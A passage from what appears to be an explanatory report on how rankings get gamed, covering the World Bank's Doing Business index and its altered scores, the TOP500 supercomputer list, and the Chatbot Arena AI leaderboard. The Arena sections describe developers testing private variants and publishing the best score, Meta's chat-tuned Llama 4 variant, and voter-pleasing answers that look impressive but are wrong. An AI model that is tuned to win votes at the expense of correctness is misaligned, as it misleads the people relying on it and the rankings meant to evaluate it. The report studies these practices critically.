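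The survey and the questionnaire did not describe identical projects, and firms that gave up on a permit would not appear in the average. But these differences should matter less in comparisons of the same country over time. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's earlier working paper, *How Business Is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, made such comparisons for countries with more than one survey. When the official number of days fell, the number firms reported was as likely to rise as to fall. This is the strongest evidence that many of the reforms raised a score without a matching improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

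Governments did not necessarily mean to deceive anyone. A ministry may shorten a procedure in good faith, and local officials may then ignore the change. Simplifying the law can even help in countries with weak states, since Kar and colleagues found that stricter rules there were associated with less compliance.

*The Power of Ranking* looked for gaming of the index in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it. People who suspect gaming usually mention Georgia, whose government announced that the country would rise from 100th into the top 20 within two years. Judith Kelley, who co-wrote the study, told Knowledge at Wharton that several accounts describe countries gaming the index and that "Georgia comes to mind".

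Tax revenue offers a partial check on whether a high score came at the public's expense. Kar and colleagues report that Georgia had the third-best score for ease of paying taxes, 87 out of 100, and collected about 3 per cent of national income in corporate tax. Uruguay had the third-worst score, 35, and collected the same share. Across all the countries, the score and the share collected were roughly uncorrelated. Georgia's friendly tax rules had evidently not wiped out its tax revenue, but the score is also a poor guide to how much tax companies paid.

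### India's climb

India made the most conspicuous effort to raise its rank. Narendra Modi blamed the country's poor rank on the governing party while campaigning to become prime minister. After taking office in 2014, he promised to raise India to 50th place, and later to 30th. About a month after Modi announced the plan, the responsible department published 46 proposals that, according to Doshi and colleagues, matched the Bank's measures almost exactly. One of the resulting reforms cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. Officials also lobbied the Bank for better scores.

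The government then copied the method at home and, with the Bank's help, ranked India's states on a 98-point reform plan. Before an election in Bihar, the finance minister attacked the state's chief minister because Bihar had come 21st, while Modi's home state of Gujarat had come first.

Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer without the ranking. The ranking mostly affected which reforms India made, because officials could see from the index which procedures to shorten. Doshi and colleagues did not assess whether India would have gained more from other reforms, so the case shows that effort shifted towards what the index measured, but not that the shift was wasteful.

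In October 2017 the Bank announced that India had jumped from 130th to 100th. How much of this did the reforms earn? For the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018), Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the ranks as if the method had stayed the same. When the Bank changed a measure, it published that year's scores under both the old and the new versions. India's score for getting credit in 2014 was 81.25 under the old version and 65 under the new, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25 to remove the artificial drop. With every such change smoothed out, India rose by only 5 places instead of 30. (Their first estimate was 7, before a reader spotted a coding error.)

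Shanta Devarajan, a senior World Bank economist, replied in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018) that India had carried out eight reforms in a year, which only two other countries had matched. He said that ranks are relative by nature, and that the Bank had changed its measures after wide consultation and discouraged comparisons across those changes. He also rejected the suggestion that new entrants had moved India's rank, since the only country the Bank had added in four years was Somalia, which ranked last.

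In an answer republished by Scroll.in, Sandefur accepted that India's reforms were real, but noted that the Bank's press release had put the jump in its headline. He had also found that seven of the 30 places came from a simpler error, comparing a new figure with an outdated one. The Bank had since revised India's score for the previous year from 55.27 to 56.05, and on the revised figures India would have started from 123rd.

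India continued to climb, reaching 63rd by the 2020 report. But most of the jump that Modi advertised to investors disappears when the method is held constant. Many countries' scores were so close together that small changes in method could move a country many places in the ranking.

### Chile's complaint

The same weakness caused a scandal in January 2018. Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had lost faith in the index's integrity, and he apologised to Chile. Chile's rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, risen under the conservative Sebastián Piñera, and fallen again when Bachelet returned. According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, Chile's overall rank had moved between 25th and 57th, and its rank for paying taxes dropped from 33rd to 120th after the Bank added a new measure.

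Romer seemed to be alleging political bias, but within days he withdrew the suggestion, writing that there had been no sign of manipulation. He resigned later that month. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, wrote to Chile's finance minister that management did not share Romer's doubts about the rankings. Sandefur and Wadhwa confirmed that Chile's swings came largely from changes in method. They thought a plot unlikely, and found smaller discrepancies for most other countries. But the Bank had chosen its methods knowing how they would affect the results, which left room for suspicion even if nobody abused that knowledge.

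In 2013, an outside panel reviewing the report after complaints from China had recommended dropping the overall ranks. Defenders, such as the economist Steve Hanke, argued that without ranks the report would lose its usefulness as a policy tool, and the Bank kept the ranks.

### The altered scores

Bank staff had altered China's score three months before Romer spoke. The public learned of it only after members of the Doing Business team reported irregularities to their managers in June 2020. The Bank paused the report that August. Its internal auditors then interviewed 15 members of the team, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of those nine said they had done so. The auditors also counted 112 changes made late in producing three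 reports. Nine of the changes lacked a properly documented reason, and these were the irregularities that staff had reported.

In December 2020 the Bank published corrections, which Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* and Swarajya's *World Bank revises down China's Ease of Doing Business 2018 ranking* summarise:

| Country | Report | Published rank | Corrected rank | Other effect of the changes |
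|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th | Hid a fall of seven places |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62nd | 63rd | Made it the top improver |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th | None |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34th | 28th | Removed it from the top ten improvers |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who was responsible. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on about 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

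In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China's support mattered. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that their country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. In October the draft of the next report ranked China 85th. Its score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked close to it had improved more.

Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised it to 70th. According to the investigators, Georgieva then took charge and ruled this out for political reasons. The next idea was to count only the better of China's two cities, Beijing and Shanghai, but applying that rule to every country would have raised the scores of China's competitors too. Finally, a small group looked for figures they could change with some justification and without affecting other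 countries' scores. They altered three, for starting a business, legal rights in borrowing and paying taxes. This raised China's score by less than one point out of 100 and returned it to 78th.

The investigators concluded that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index and a co-author of the 2005 staff paper on keeping score, had worked with the team on these changes at Georgieva's request. By 2019 Djankov was the director in charge of the report. That year's draft list of top improvers had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down, and when a check confirmed Jordan's data, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes to Saudi Arabia's score concerned a new sales tax, and the team made a matching change for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar system. Djankov also had the team leave out three of Azerbaijan's reforms,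 though staff had checked most of the country's data and found it accurate.

Those accused disputed much of this. Kim said that staff might have mistaken a wish to be kept informed for an instruction, and the investigators found no proof of a direct order. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, in a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 report, though the investigators had an email in which he approved the changes. He defended the treatment of Azerbaijan, whose government he suspected of influencing the experts who supplied the country's data. He attributed the Saudi change to two other officials, who denied asking for Jordan's removal.

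Altering the scores fits the definition of gaming, but the Bank's own staff did it, and the investigators did not accuse any government of misconduct. The ranking gave China and the Bank something to bargain over, although even without an index China would have wanted influence at the Bank and the Bank would have wanted China's money. A change of less than a point in the underlying score would hardly have been worth the trouble if it had not moved China seven places in the ranking.

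The Bank also sold governments advice on improving the conditions the index measured. Saudi Arabia was a large customer, and in January 2019 Djankov predicted there that the Bank's advice would bring significant gains in the index. Most of the employees interviewed raised this conflict of interest. Machen and colleagues warned that the arrangement could give the impression of "a pay-to-play scheme".

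The Bank's board released the findings on 16 September 2021, and the Bank discontinued Doing Business. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer, the former chief economist, who was responsible for the 2017 report, treats the affair as proof that people were right to worry about how easy the ranks were to manipulate.

### B-READY

The Bank launched a replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, in 2024. It covers ten topics and separately scores the quality of regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice. Lawder reports in *World Bank launches new business climate survey* that the Bank designed these three categories to avoid the problems of the old ranking, and that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one of them in the first edition.

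The new index combines experts' answers with surveys of firms, the kind of evidence that had exposed the gap between law and practice. A government can still raise its regulation score by shortening a procedure on paper, but its efficiency score should rise little unless companies notice a difference. The Bank also says it now considers the interests of workers, consumers and the environment, which partly answers the objection that Doing Business treated regulation purely as a burden.

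Surveying firms takes time, and the Bank has introduced the index in stages. The first edition covered 50 economies, and the second, published on 29 December 2025, covered 101. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* describes the second as an interim edition and says a fuller one in 2026 will complete the rollout. AzRanking's *World Bank's Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan's financial services* says the Bank plans to cover 164 countries by the end of 2026. The Bank aims to cover about 180 by 2027, slightly fewer than Doing Business did.

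Governments still pay attention to the index. MyJoyOnline reports that officials, business leaders and Bank staff in Ghana held a working session on removing the obstacles identified by the index, which gave the country only 34 points out of 100 for market competition. Overall ranks have also continued, even though the scores are now separate. In January 2026, the head of the Philippines' Anti-Red Tape Authority welcomed the country's "overall placement" of 53rd out of 101, according to The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026).

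## The TOP500 list of supercomputers

The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners or manufacturers submit a test result. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the list started in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany, and has come out every June and November since. Politicians and journalists also use it to compare countries by which one holds first place or has the most entries. It resembles the newer country AI indices, some of which count computing power.

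The November 2026 edition ranks China's LineShine first, at 2.198 exaflops. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that.) Three American machines and one German machine follow. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, which puts China seventh by number of systems. The top ten had not changed since June, and TOP500 (2026) reports only 27 new systems, the fewest ever.

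### What the test rewards

The score comes from the Linpack benchmark, which times a computer as it solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. The n × n matrix A is dense, meaning that almost none of its entries are zero. The operator chooses n, and the standard method takes about ⅔n³ calculations.

LineShine's entry in the list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives n as 37,647,359, so the run took about 3.56 × 10²² calculations. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, says it lasted 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Dividing the number of calculations by the number of seconds gives the published speed of 2.198 exaflops. At the listed power of 42.2 megawatts, the run used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

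The matrix has n² entries but the work grows with n³, so each entry is used in about 25 million calculations. A processor can load a block of the matrix and work on it for a long time before it needs more data. Linpack therefore favours machines with a lot of raw arithmetic power, such as those with many graphics processors (GPUs), and slow memory and low-bandwidth networks reduce scores relatively little.

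Many scientific simulations have the opposite needs. Their matrices are mostly zeros, and the processor does a few calculations on each number it fetches and then waits for the next. Jack Dongarra, who introduced Linpack and co-founded the TOP500, helped design a second test, HPCG, to imitate this kind of work. Every machine scores far lower on it, as the results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) show:

| Machine | Country | Linpack rank | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | Linpack score divided by HPCG score |
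|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 1 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 100 |
| El Capitan | United States | 2 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 104 |
| Frontier | United States | 3 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 96 |
| Aurora | United States | 4 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 180 |
| HPC7 | Italy | 6 | 572 | 5.9 | 96 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 9 | 442 | 16.0 | 28 |

LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG, where Fugaku, a machine from 2020, still ranks third. Aurora is 77 per cent faster than HPC7 on Linpack but slightly slower on HPCG. On a third test, which allows the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, El Capitan is more than twice as fast as LineShine, which ranks fourth.

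### First place as an argument for money

China first topped the list in November 2010, with Tianhe-1A. Two months later, in his State of the Union address, President Barack Obama told Congress that China had just become home to the world's fastest computer, then asked for more research spending.

Japan had already debated this in 2009, when a government panel looking for savings questioned the cost of a planned machine, the K computer. One member, the legislator Renho, asked what was wrong with being number two. The panel recommended virtually freezing the project, but scientists protested and the government restored most of the money. K took first place in June 2011. The European Commission's 2016 plan for a European Cloud Initiative made rank an explicit goal. It proposed buying two prototype supercomputers, one of which would rank among the top three in the world.

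Chinese budget decisions are harder to follow, but officials advertise the results. Shenzhen's city government reported LineShine's first place on its website, Shenzhen Government Online, in *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026). An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times presented the rank as proof that China could build such a machine on its own despite American export controls.

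A high rank, or the lack of one, is evidently useful to people asking for money. It is harder to show that rankings changed how much governments spent. The best-documented case is the American response to China's Tianhe machines. Tianhe-2, which cost about $390 million, took first place in June 2013 and kept it for six editions of the list. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese institutions connected with the two machines because it believed China was using them for nuclear weapons work. Tianhe-2's operators could no longer get the Intel chips they wanted for an upgrade and used a Chinese design instead. In July 2015 Obama signed an executive order whose goals included an exascale computer, roughly 100 times as fast as existing 10-petaflop machines.

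Both decisions had motives other than China's lead, though their timing suggests a reaction to it. The order defined its target by speed on the government's own applications rather than on Linpack. The Department of Energy held meetings to plan for exascale computing in 2007, three years before Tianhe-1A topped the list. The department also needs simulations to maintain its nuclear weapons because it no longer tests them by exploding them, and El Capitan's main purpose is to run those simulations. The United States would very probably have had an exascale programme without losing first place, though the loss may have helped win support for it.

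Progress was also slower than a race would suggest. America did not regain first place until 2018, and its first exascale machine, Frontier, entered the list in 2022, seven years after the order. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, writes that supercomputer performance no longer doubles every two years and blames budgets more than technology. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 per cent in the six months to November 2026. At that rate it would take about eight years to double.

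LineShine could yet provoke a stronger response. At the conference where the June list was released, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University predicted that America would panic at losing its lead and give the Department of Energy more money for supercomputing. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, also thinks this is likely. It is too early to tell whether they are right, and people in the field stand to benefit from the extra funding.

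### Machines built or entered for the list

Lockwood (2025) writes in *SC'25 recap* that supercomputing has long treated "the big machine and the big number as its top priority". Some buyers have resisted. In 2012 the American centre that ran Blue Waters, one of the fastest machines of its day, declined to submit a Linpack result to the TOP500. One of the project's leaders argued that the list pushed centres to buy arithmetic speed at the expense of things like memory. This kind of investment distortion is hard to prove from the machines themselves, because centres have other reasons to buy GPUs, which also save electricity and run AI programs.

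Virginia Tech came closer to building a machine just to rank on the list. In 2003 it assembled 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a system that ranked third that November. Their memory could not correct errors, which made the system unsuitable for long scientific calculations, and the university replaced the computers the next year. But the university learned how to build a large machine cheaply, and the rebuilt version ranked seventh.

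LineShine shows that one can tell little about this kind of gaming from a Linpack score alone. According to Lockwood's reconstruction, its network has much less bandwidth between distant parts of the machine, which does little to slow Linpack. But LineShine is evidently a working scientific computer. It also leads on HPCG, and its users told the June conference that they had entered 14 papers, based on work done on the machine, for the Gordon Bell Prize, the field's best-known award. Three of the papers became finalists.

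The number of systems per country is much easier to inflate than first place. Any large cluster can enter if someone runs Linpack on it, even if its owner bought it to serve web pages. China had 37 systems on the list in June 2015 and 109 six months later. By November 2019 it had 228, nearly twice the American total. Morgan ignores the many clusters at cloud and telecom companies, mainly in China, because they skew the list away from its purpose: "These machines are not doing real HPC work, and everyone knows it." (HPC is high-performance computing.)

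These entries fit the definition of gaming if the count is supposed to measure scientific computing. But they need not be part of a government campaign, because manufacturers can submit results themselves, and a large share of the list is good advertising for a company that sells servers.

### China's withdrawal

Accounts of when China left the list differ. Lockwood dates its absence from 2016. *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James, 2026) dates it from about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) from 2023. The sources seem to describe different stages of the departure. Before LineShine, China's last new number one appeared in 2016, but ordinary clusters kept the country's total above 200 systems until 2020, and the total then fell steadily.

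The usual explanation is American export controls, under which a centre that announced a fast machine risked losing access to the chips for its next one. Lin showed the June conference a slide that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. In Lockwood's summary, the United States had turned the ranking into "a hitlist".

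The match does not prove that a place on the TOP500 caused the sanctions. American officials would have been interested in the centres with the fastest machines anyway, and the reason they gave was military use. But a high rank at least publicised a centre's machine, and a centre that kept quiet lost little besides prestige.

Chinese centres kept building supercomputers. Researchers know of some unlisted machines because scientists published work done on them, and a Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize for calculations on a new Sunway system. Morgan lists two: OceanLight in Qingdao, with a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflops, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with a peak of 2.05. Linpack scores are always below the theoretical peak. LineShine scored 80 per cent of its peak and Frontier 66 per cent, so OceanLight would probably have scored between 1.0 and 1.2 exaflops, about the same as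 Frontier when it entered the list in 2022 as the first exascale machine.

China built machines of this size when it could expect no public credit for them. This is fairly good evidence that military and scientific demand, and rivalry with America, were reason enough to build them without the ranking.

The withdrawal damaged the TOP500 more than the law schools' boycott damaged U.S. News, which could still rank the absent schools from public data. The TOP500 cannot list a system if its owner withholds the result. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) correctly described Germany's JUPITER Booster as the first exascale system on the list outside the United States, but a reader could easily have concluded that China had no exascale systems.

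When LineShine entered the list in June 2026, Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted it and wanted recognition, but not that it was the fastest. One likely reason for the submission is that the threat of US export restrictions no longer deterred China. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List since 2021, and LineShine uses processors designed in China. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California suspects that China wants to persuade the world that export controls are useless.

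Lockwood quotes another explanation from The New York Times. Dongarra had heard in China that the designers built the machine without government money and so felt free to submit it. This is a little odd, since *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) names the national supercomputing centre as one of the builders. Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission. If so, the entry may reflect what scientists wanted more than government policy. No other big Chinese system has joined the list since.

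### The missing AI clusters

Most of the largest AI clusters are also absent. Microsoft's Eagle is seventh, but Reuters reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google mostly do not compete for places. Reuters also cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which found that Colossus, the cluster belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Goodrich thinks LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies took part.

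These companies have no sanctions to fear, but they have little to gain. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, while AI models mostly run on 16 bits or fewer. The test would also occupy a whole cluster for hours that its owner could use to train models or serve customers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls the test a distraction for the owners of private clusters.

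A rough calculation suggests that the TOP500 leaves out most of the world's AI computing capacity. 翁 reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this capacity equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Eagle has 14,400 H100s and scored 561 petaflops. At the same rate per chip, 15 million would reach about 585 exaflops, 30 times the total for the entire TOP500. The true ratio is lower because many newer AI chips are relatively weak at 64-bit arithmetic, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

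Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The machines on the list are growing slowly, so the fastest expansion in computing is taking place mostly among machines that their owners never entered in the ranking, and commercial rivalry has been enough to drive it.

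## Chatbot Arena and the selective testing of models

Several of the cloud companies that ignore the TOP500 compete for places on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in May 2023. It became a company in April 2025, was called LMArena for a while, and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its main table, for everyday text conversation, covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes, according to Arena (2026). The company has separate tables for web development, search, images and video, and in October 2026 it added an Alignment Index for AI agents.

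Arena is appealing partly because it is less vulnerable to contamination than a fixed benchmark. Visitors bring new questions every day, and there is no answer key to leak. But developers have found other ways to improve their scores.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a question and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. Arena throws out votes from conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its identity. These made up less than 4 per cent of all votes in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

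Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings, because simply counting wins would favor a model that had faced weak opponents. The method gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Arena then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four. Their strengths are then in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, so A should beat C nine times out of ten, even if the two have never been compared.

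Arena converts the strengths to ratings on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the table for the first week of September 2026. The last column applies the formula to it, ignoring ties:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes | Share of votes the leader should win against it |
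|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 52.2% |
| 20 | GLM-5.3 (max) | 1482 ± 7 | 7,668 | 53.6% |

The leader should win about 503 of every thousand contests against the second-placed model. It should win only about 522 against the tenth-placed model, which is 15 points behind, a difference few visitors would notice.

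The error margins are also wider than the gap between the top models. A margin is about twice the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a rating. It shrinks as votes accumulate, so new models, which usually get the most attention, have the least certain ratings. A more recent Arena table shows a plausible range of ranks for each model. The leader, from Google, has a rating of 1526 ± 10 and could rank anywhere from first to third. Meta's model, in third place, could rank from first to eighth.

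### Private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. A developer can test several versions of a model this way without publishing the scores, and then release the one that did best. These unpublished versions are called private variants.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was. They assembled records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Those records left out private variants, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate table for images. They found no private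 variants from academic laboratories.

Models can be wrong about who made them, and the three months included the run-up to a big Meta release, so the counts are a poor guide to which company does this most. The researchers also had an interest in the matter. Hemmadi (2025), in *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, reports that eight of the 13 worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose best model was then 19th on the list, or for its research arm. However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that some of its authors had submitted models, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper later that year.

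### The best of twenty

Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests twenty identical variants, each with a standard error of 5 points. That is realistic for a model with about 3,000 votes, since one with 3,240 votes in the September table had a margin of ±10. Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky, and the developer keeps the luckiest. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the average excess is:

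| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 20 | 9 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

Nine points would have lifted the sixth-placed model in September, with 1498, level with the leader.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

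LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by keeping the best score. The company's criticism of the paper's simulation is stronger. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table above.

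Arena also argues that the excess soon disappears, because voting continues after release. If a model's score was 9 points too high after 3,000 votes in testing, 27,000 new votes would shrink the excess to about 1 point. But a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days, before most of the new votes arrive.

Testing can also find a model that people actually prefer. Suppose the true ratings of the twenty variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best score will then be about 13 points above the group's average, with about half of that lead coming from luck and half from Arena voters' real preference for the model. LMArena says this early feedback is good for both developers and users. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by the company's first replies. He wrote that if vendors can test dozens of models and quietly drop all but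 the highest scorer, Arena is actively encouraging them to game the system, and the public loses a useful signal of how good each vendor is at building models.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Its announcement gave the Maverick model an Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place, and attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The public could download only a different version. People who tried it found that it did not write like the model on Arena, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis.

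Arena then published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. By November 2026 it had fallen to 260th, mostly because newer models had overtaken it.

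Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one had been optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and blamed their uneven quality on early problems at the services running them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

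Meta would probably have tested chat-friendly variants without any leaderboard, since it runs its own chatbot. But advertising the rating of a model that customers couldn't download makes little sense without a public ranking. The episode therefore fits the definition of gaming well, and the ranking's effect is unusually clear. The fall from second to 32nd also shows that tuning a model for voters can matter far more than the few points a developer gains by luck.

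### What voters reward

Long, well-formatted answers had an advantage on Arena before Llama 4. In August 2024 the site's operators published an analysis showing that length affected votes most, while lists, headings and bold type had smaller effects. They introduced a correction called style control, which adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model so that the calculation can attribute part of a win to style rather than to the chatbot. With this correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

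That is consistent with a complaint from the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Hemmadi, that Claude 3.5 was "top tier in my personal use" but ranked very low on Arena.

Arena has since made similar corrections for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from contests inserted into ordinary chats, and found that these visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Such corrections only work for features Arena can count, so a confidently wrong answer may still beat a correct but hesitant one.

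Surge AI claims that this happens often. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. It describes voters choosing an impressive-looking answer over a correct one, and reports that the customised Maverick, when asked the time, replied with a bulleted list of options, bold text and emojis. However, Surge AI sells data from paid human evaluators, so it benefits if people distrust volunteers. Many votes also compare two nearly equal answers, on which even careful judges would often disagree.

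Arena's tables suggest that pleasing voters in conversation is different from doing demanding work well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the web-development table in first place in September 2026, 35 points ahead of the next model, but no OpenAI model was in the top 15 of the main text table on 22 November. In that table, Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had first listed in February, was one point ahead of the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI would presumably have placed higher in the text table if it wanted first place there above all else, so the incentive to top that table seems limited.

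### Unequal access to votes

Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more of Arena's data than others. A developer can usually see the visitor's question in each contest its model enters, so more contests give it more examples of what Arena's visitors ask. In early 2025, the most heavily used model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, compared with up to 3.3 per cent for Reka, a small startup. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data over the whole period, and Google 19.2 per cent.

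Entering more variants also gives a developer more data. When Cohere entered three variants instead of one, its share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large laboratories own many of those models. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of contests, not the 8.8 per cent that the paper implied. The figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The paper counts 8.9 per cent for models whose makers publish everything and another 29.7 per cent for models with downloadable weights but fewer other details. Together these make 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

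The data can be valuable because users repeat questions. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only how much of the training material came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers. As a check, they also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

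| Share of training material from Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. The paper concludes that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is not reliable evidence about scores from live human votes. The researchers chose ArenaHard partly because its rankings had a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's, but that correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on Arena's data.

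Whether this kind of training is gaming is also debatable. Practice on real people's questions may make a model more useful to those people, and there is little reason to expect it to improve scores on a multiple-choice exam. A test on questions from people who had never used Arena would have provided better evidence. The experiment does show that developers with more Arena data could have an advantage on Arena-like questions, but not how many of them used that advantage.

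### Arena's new rules

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But it promised changes, and its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) stated explicitly that every developer could test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the winner's score would be labelled "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

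The rules have become stricter since then. From September 2025, a "preliminary" label has applied to any model that the site tested anonymously before release, however many variants there were. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, compares with the critics' main recommendations as follows:

| Recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's current policy |
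|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, with no withdrawals | Not adopted. Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | No stated limit beyond what the system can handle |
| Retire open and proprietary models in equal proportions | Not adopted |
| Choose contests so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments |
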